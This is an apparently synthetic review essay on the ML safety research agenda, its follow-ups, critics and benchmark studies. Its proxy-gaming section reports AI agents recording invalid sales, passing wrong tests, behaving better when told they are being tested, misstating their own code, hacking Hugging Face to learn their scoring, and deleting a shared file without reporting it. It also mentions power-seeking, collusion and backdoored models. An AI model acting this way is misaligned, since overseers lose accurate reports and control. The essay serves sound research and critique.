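Training seems to be part of the cause. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. Four of them work as follows.

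- Sales: the model has not reached its quarterly quota, and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale.
- Customer service: the model has to send every customer a link for rating its work, but can leave the link out when the customer is angry.
- Data entry: one task file is empty, and the model can make up an answer that passes a simple format check.
- Programming: one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so only incorrect code can pass them all.

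The researchers compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. In every pair, the later model exploited its task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings without coding and 301%, to about four times the earlier rate, in settings with coding. Much of the training probably involved code, which may explain the gap. Greater ability could also explain some of the increase, since the earlier models sometimes struggled to get far enough in a task to cheat. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular flaw, substantially reduced the cheating but did not end it.

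Other tests give very different rates. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers 13 models from four companies, with cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, cheated in 0.6% of cases. In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan reported rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

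*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluations, warns against pooling such figures, because tests differ in what they count as cheating and in whether models can inspect the scoring code. Even results from a single test may not generalise. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is therefore reassuring mainly for situations like those Gray Swan tested.

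Low rates may also mean that a model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, describes a small experiment with an environment that offers a tempting shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the older Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

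Peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this line because it had looked the most telling in earlier tests. In a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. Peralice at first took some of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grader mistakes, but found on closer reading that the model had made false statements about the numbers in its own code.

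METR had warned of something like this in 2025. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they discourage cheating but also reward cheating that the monitor misses. METR thought it might be safer to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fix them. It also advised checking more carefully for cheating if the obvious cases stopped.

Proxy gaming can also have consequences outside a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

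By 2026, proxy gaming looked much more like a separate research area than it had in 2022. Researchers have built several benchmarks for it, and NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers of leading models describe efforts to detect and prevent it. Many of the methods still come from robustness and monitoring, as the 2022 post largely expected, but its account of the problem was less accurate because it did not consider models that understand the goal and game the measure anyway.

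### When the values themselves change

A proxy that is accurate today can be wrong in twenty years. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people recently had to decide whether to infect volunteers for medical research and how to distribute vaccines fairly, and they expect new questions to arise, such as what to do if many people spend most of their time talking to chatbots. Value clarification means using ML to help answer such questions, so that powerful systems do not keep pursuing outdated goals.

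"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed starting with a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad. Later systems might predict which philosophy papers would become influential, find flaws in goals people had written down, or simulate "reflective equilibrium", the state people reach after adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree.

The 2022 post raised the problem's importance from two to three and said that nobody was working on it. The main worry was "lock-in", in which powerful AI spreads whatever values are current and makes them hard to change. The post also reports objections that moral philosophy may make no progress, that general intelligence may bring philosophical skill without special effort, and that people may not trust moral arguments from a machine.

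The worry about trust seems the most serious, because philosophy has no agreed set of correct answers to check a system against. Developers would have to reward a system for arguments that experts find convincing, and models can game proxies based on human approval. A system could earn a high reward for a persuasive argument with a bad conclusion. Value clarification therefore depends on progress against proxy gaming, which may be another reason to doubt that it is tractable yet.

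### Unintended consequences

Goals can have bad results even when nobody games them. Engineers who modernised the world with new technology changed the climate without intending to. Some online platforms maximised clicks as a rough measure of enjoyment and ended up with addicted users whose wellbeing had fallen.

The agenda suggests building agents that prefer reversible actions and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. In one of Gray Swan's test cases, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. It then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but it is also an irreversible side effect. Moving the file to an archive, or asking the other team first, would have done the job with much less risk.

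A general preference for reversible actions is harder to build. One method is to reward an agent for keeping many options open, but an agent has more options when it has more resources and control. The 2022 post set irreversibility aside because current methods might therefore encourage agents to seek power. That would work against another aim of the agenda, which lists power-seeking among the unintended goals that researchers should try to prevent.

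### Defending software with ML

Systemic safety concerns the model's surroundings rather than the model itself. An attacker who breaks into the ordinary software around an ML system may be able to control or steal the system. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected ML to make attacks cheaper, faster and available to people with less skill. They asked researchers to concentrate on techniques that are "clearly defensive", such as detecting intruders and malicious programs. The 2022 post explicitly excludes automated tools that break into systems to test them.

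Defensive and offensive uses of ML in cybersecurity are hard to separate. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* suggests using ML to find vulnerabilities in code, but a newly found flaw is useful to attackers until someone fixes it. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that future systems would also write the fixes.

The same skill can serve both attack and defense. For instance, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them when given suitable tools. The 2022 post records a related objection that work in this area will do good only if funders strongly discourage research on attack capabilities.

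Some readers doubt that any of this belongs in AI safety. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, written by an engineer, asks whether the field is meant to protect humanity from misaligned AI or AI from hackers, and sees no clear link between cyberdefence and giving AI human values. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replies that a responsible developer's precautions do little good if someone steals its models and uses them irresponsibly.

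Woodside's reply is convincing, but it mainly supports protecting the computers that hold powerful models. One criticism in the 2022 post is that securing those models could be worthwhile while improving security in general would not be. The case for general cyberdefence depends on a further argument in the post, that attacks on power grids and other infrastructure could start conflicts between major powers, and that countries at war would have strong reasons to build dangerous AI. This argument is plausible, but it involves many steps, each of which adds uncertainty.

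### Forecasting and advice

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even reliable ML will not be safe if the institutions in charge of it make poor decisions. Nuclear weapons worked reliably throughout the Cold War, but misunderstandings still brought the world close to catastrophe several times. To improve such decisions, the paper proposes systems that forecast events such as political developments and epidemics, and advisory systems that raise questions a leader has overlooked, suggest options or look up how often similar crises have turned out badly.

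Researchers could test a forecasting system by giving it only data from before a major historical event and checking whether it predicts the event. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The score gives little weight to rare events. Suppose that exactly one of 100 possible disasters happens. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance scores 0.0099, and one who calls them all impossible scores 0.0100. The second forecaster ruled out a disaster that happened, yet scores only 0.0001 worse. This lends some support to the 2022 post's remark that benchmarks would need decades of data to measure skill at predicting extreme events. The post also cites the writer Nassim Taleb's argument that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves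 them more exposed to such events. The agenda warned against over-reliance too, and against presenting forecasts in ways that encourage risk-taking.

Another criticism is that research on forecasting could make models more capable in general, because prediction is central to intelligence. The post calls the whole area tentative for this reason and advises dropping it if this side effect is hard to avoid.

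*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* objects to forecasting as well as cyberdefence. The engineer accepts that better forecasts would benefit humanity but does not see what they have to do with making ML safe. Woodside's point about stolen models does not answer this objection. Whether forecasting belongs in ML safety depends on how the field is defined. The agenda's broad definition covers a tool that helps a government avoid a rash decision about AI. If safety means only preventing a model from pursuing the wrong goals, forecasting is a useful application of ML that belongs to another field.

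## What the Center for AI Safety built on the paper, and criticism of its framing

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, built a second list of problems, a course and several competitions around the four areas. Most of the critics discussed here responded to this later work, to the 2016 agenda or to AI safety in general, so some of their points apply less well to the 2021 paper.

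### A second list of problems

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 follow-up post by Hendrycks and his co-author, again covers twelve problems in four areas, but not the same twelve. It explains how each problem relates to existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and refers readers to the 2021 paper for specific projects.

Under alignment, the post adds power-averseness, which means that models avoid gaining more power than they need. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent has a reason to seek it. One idea is to have a second model predict, before the agent starts, how much power a task requires. Hendrycks and his co-author gave the problem the highest rating for importance, and also for neglectedness, since only a handful of people were working on it. They also listed the objection that no military would want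 such a restraint unless its rivals accepted it too.

Under systemic safety, the post adds cooperative AI, which the 2021 paper had mentioned only as a possible later topic. A group of AI systems that cooperate well might be able to restrain one that seeks power, but they might also collude against people. The post proposes training general dispositions, such as a willingness to help strangers, that are of little use for collusion.

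For each problem, Hendrycks and his co-author also discuss "capabilities externalities", the ways safety research can make models more capable in general as a side effect. They judged these effects rather than measuring them. They expected few from calibration research, which usually adjusts a finished model without changing its accuracy, and thought power-averseness would, if anything, make models less capable by limiting their options.

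### The course and the competitions

The description of the Center for AI Safety's course *Introduction to ML Safety* opens with the first two sentences of the 2021 paper's abstract, almost word for word. The syllabus starts with safety engineering, covers the paper's four areas and ends with existential risk. Students in ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme, tried the course in 2022. The following year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) counted about 100 participants in two online groups.

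| Area | 2021 agenda | 2022 post | Course syllabus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black Swans, attacks | Attacks | Attacks, long tails |
| Monitoring | Anomalies, representative outputs, hidden functionality | Anomalies, uncertainty, trojans, transparency | Anomalies, uncertainty, transparency, trojans, emergent behaviour |
| Alignment | Value learning, values into action, proxy gaming, value clarification, unintended consequences | Power-averseness, honesty, moral decisions, moral philosophy | Honesty, value learning, machine ethics, intrasystem goals |
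| Systemic safety | Cybersecurity, informed decisions | Cyberdefence, better judgement, cooperative AI | Better judgement, cyberdefence, cooperative AI |

The course's third area was originally called "Alignment", but it is called "Control" in a later syllabus, with no explanation for the change. Perhaps "alignment" had come to mean training models to give answers that people prefer. Hendrycks considers such preferences a poor guide to human values.

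The competitions vary in how clearly they derive from the paper. In 2022, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered three prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference, for work on the visible and unforeseen attacks that the agenda had recommended studying. The announcement, kept in CAIS's *CAIS Field Building*, clearly borrows from the 2021 text, using nearly the same words. The Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023 match the format that the paper proposed for testing backdoor detectors. Hendrycks's involvement makes a connection likely, although CAIS's descriptions do not cite the paper. The 2023 edition added a track on attacking language models and drew over 125 teams.

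SafeBench, a contest for new safety benchmarks, kept the names robustness, monitoring and alignment, and called its fourth category "safety applications". The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a 2025 newsletter issue, also announced the winners. Nearly 100 entries competed for $250,000 from the funder Schmidt Sciences. Three won $50,000 each:

- Cybench: 40 professional-level hacking exercises.
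- AgentDojo: 97 realistic tasks and over 600 security tests for agents that read untrusted data.
- BackdoorLLM: a comparison of ways to plant backdoors in language models.

Five won $20,000 each:

- CVE-Bench: whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications.
- JailBreakV: whether jailbreaks written for text models also work on models that accept images.
- Poser: 324 pairs of models, one consistently aligned and one deceptively misaligned, for testing whether a detector can tell them apart from their internals.
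- Situational Awareness Dataset: over 13,000 questions about what a model knows of itself and its situation.
- BioLP-bench: whether models can find and correct errors in laboratory protocols.

CAIS did not say which category each winner belonged to. By the 2021 definitions, AgentDojo and JailBreakV concern robustness, and the other six fit best under monitoring because they help people find hidden behaviour or dangerous abilities. None of the eight tests whether a model has learned what people value. This may reflect what researchers know how to measure more than what the judges wanted.

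By late 2026, the Center for AI Safety had moved towards a wider audience. Its home page features an introductory Coursera course that includes governance, a course based on its textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and a fellowship on AI's effects on society. It also lists CheatBench, a September 2026 benchmark for reward gaming by AI agents. Its subject matches one of the problems in the 2021 paper, but many groups were studying reward gaming by then, so the overlap isn't evidence that CheatBench drew on the paper.

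### What CAIS thought its programmes were worth

In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety estimated how much research its events produced, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. An hour of a professor's time counts ten times as much as an hour of a research scientist's, and an hour of a PhD student's time counts a tenth as much. Research on trojans counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

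A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it. In CAIS's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers and gives each a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. That is 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars. The full model also accounts for people leaving the field, changes in productivity over a career and the lower value of later work.

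| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Social at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Funding a scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student to study trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social looks about 170 times as cost-effective as hiring a scientist. CAIS warns that most of the inputs came from "a short moment of thought", and that the important ones are very small numbers. For the challenge, staff assumed that 2% of the research by participating scientists, professors and PhD students would later shift towards trojans. They got such figures by asking people what they believed, and say this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number.

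The social's benefit comes from similarly slight changes in what guests later study. If the true effect were a tenth of the estimate, the social would still yield about 2,900 QARYs per million dollars, far more than hiring a scientist. If the event does not change anyone's research, it yields nothing. The model cannot be used to determine which case is true, so CAIS suggests comparing participants' publication records before and after with those of a control group.

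### Whether the areas overlap

In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer likes the idea of several layers of defence but finds the four areas "rather fuzzy". The engineer asks why a robust model, if that means one whose goals carry over from training to the real world, isn't already aligned. The engineer anticipates the objection that a model could carry over the wrong goal perfectly, and replies that the problem would then lie in how people set the goal.

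The engineer also doubts that the areas match the factors in the risk formula, because a detector reveals a hidden hazard but does not obviously reduce anyone's exposure to it. Woodside answers that an anomaly detector could recognise a situation in which an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there. That reduces exposure if the detector can trigger a shutdown or someone acts on its warning. The engineer also denies that systemic safety is a separate barrier, and Woodside responds by returning to the danger of stolen models.

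Woodside also has a good answer to the engineer's objection that a proxy gaming detector would only measure how badly someone had specified the goal. Suppose developers have a good but expensive measure, such as asking a large group of people, and a cheap one, such as a reward model. Woodside says a detector would be very useful if it could flag when the two were likely to disagree, without consulting the people each time.

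The engineer would prefer to define risk as the probability of an event times the severity of its consequences. The two formulas can produce the same number, because prevalence times exposure is roughly the probability and harm on contact is the severity. The disagreement is instead about which area affects which factor.

CAIS's own documents support the complaint about overlap. The 2021 paper put honesty under monitoring, while the 2022 post put it under alignment, though a footnote says lie detection would fit best under monitoring. The overlap matters little to someone choosing a project, but it matters more to anyone who multiplies the areas' effects as if they were independent, since one piece of work may affect several factors at once.

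### Existential risk in the background

The engineer wanted to know how present-day ML could lead to a catastrophe and found the course's arguments on this "surface-level". Woodside replied that the section was unfinished. The complaint applies even more to the 2021 paper, which bases its importance ratings on how far a problem contributes to "potential permanent catastrophes" but says little about how these would happen.

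In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors deliberately avoided terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas) so they wouldn't alienate readers. They hinted at existential risk or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. He wanted over a third of ML researchers to work on safety, and thought that interesting problems and professional prestige would attract them better than philosophical arguments. He also argued that safety needs many small improvements, which a few people with the purest intentions cannot make alone.

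Hendrycks then listed the connections the paper had left out. Honest models would make it harder for an AI to cooperate only until it is strong enough to turn on people. Ordinary software flaws could let powerful models spread, which he thought might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. Anomaly detectors could warn of engineered microbes and deceptive systems.

A drawback of Hendrycks's approach is that readers of the paper alone cannot check whether a rating of three is deserved. A commenter on the engineer's review defended the course's use of the same approach, saying that people can do useful technical work without accepting the arguments about extinction. The engineer answered that it might be better to drop the chapter on existential risk than to fill it mostly with quotations from famous people. CAIS soon became open about this concern, and its 2023 statement on the risk of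 extinction from AI has over 700 signatories.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to the opposite tendency, tying AI safety to existential risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they argue that this may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt predictions of existential risk resist safety measures. They reviewed 383 papers, mainly peer-reviewed, and found that most dealt with practical problems in existing systems, most commonly noise and outliers in data.

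The search may have favoured that result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers containing words that start with "safe", "robust" or "align", which would bring in much ordinary statistical work on robustness. They also left out online forums where much discussion of existential risk takes place. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was one of the 11 papers they used to find others. The paper is also closer to their position than they might expect, since Hendrycks wanted the field to welcome people who care only about present-day problems.

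### Institutions and affected people

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticise the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, not the 2021 one. They compare three problems from the 2016 agenda with real failures and find that the technical account leaves out much of what went wrong.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had a way to oversee its operators, but managers rarely reviewed their behaviour, and US investigators attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too much to be ready.

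The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. A breakthrough drug led doctors to revise the treatment of lung cancer, but its approval rested on results from 55 patients, and only four of them had lung cancer, too few to change the tool's recommendations.

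Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, test their ideas about safety against real cases, and give affected people a say. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticizes the International AI Safety Report on similar grounds.

Only some of this criticism applies to the 2021 paper. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss alarm fatigue, organisations that run dangerous equipment well and companies that cut corners. They also acknowledge the limits of "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones, and suggest that systemic safety could include tools to help regulators audit ML systems.

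The criticism partly holds, even though a paper written for technical readers has a fair reason to be narrow. An excellent detector with hardly any false alarms would not have helped Uber if managers never looked at its output. The agenda also suggests modelling the values of different stakeholders, but this does not let them object to a system.

### Safety research that tracks capability

The engineer also suspected that making an image classifier resist attacks is much the same as making it a better classifier. Woodside replied that the two are anticorrelated, since robust models tend to be less accurate. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested claims of this kind in *Safetywashing*, their word for passing off general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Most of the team, including Hendrycks, came from CAIS.

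Their method for language models had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most. If *B* is the table of scores and PC₁ the list of weights, model *i*'s capabilities score is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation.
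3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always meant a safer model.

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues call anything under 40% low.

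| What the benchmark covers | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions used to study oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Altered text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
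| Jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, including those on ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped create. More capable models scored higher on moral knowledge but did not behave better in the text games, which supports the 2021 paper's distinction between learning values and acting on them.

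The engineer and Woodside were each partly right about image classifiers. Robustness on a set of naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, as the engineer suspected, but robustness to small, deliberately calculated changes to images had a −41.8% correlation with it, as Woodside said.

Results can also depend on which metric researchers use for the same property, such as calibration. In language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second model's score is better (lower) only because the model is more accurate.

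Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in the 2021 agenda that language models produce more misconceptions as they become larger. By 2024, more capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests for this. At least by that measure, the problem no longer met the agenda's own criterion for inclusion.

A high correlation suggests that ordinary progress will improve a property anyway, so extra safety researchers may do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Their data cannot establish this, because the correlations show only that popular benchmarks are poor measures of alignment, not that the worries behind them are mistaken. The study also left out anomaly detection, trojans and transparency, which had no well-established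 benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about much of monitoring.

The exact figures are now dated, and later tests gave less consistent results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure in the original 21 models. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the set to 40. Within single companies, the correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. A correlation found in one generation of models may therefore not hold in the next.

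*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks. Those for the same ability ranked models similarly, but those for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often ranked them differently, with some correlations near or below zero. The researchers do not take this as proof of bad design, because a concept like bias may have several distinct parts. Still, a developer could choose whichever benchmark made its model look safest, without relying on gains in general capability.

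The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) now ranks models' capability and risk separately. Its *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes an AI Dashboard with leaderboards for text and vision, and a Risk Index that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour. Separate rankings make it harder to present a more capable model as a safer one, but if safety tests disagree as much as the 2026 results suggest, a model's place on the index will depend heavily on which six tests CAIS chose.
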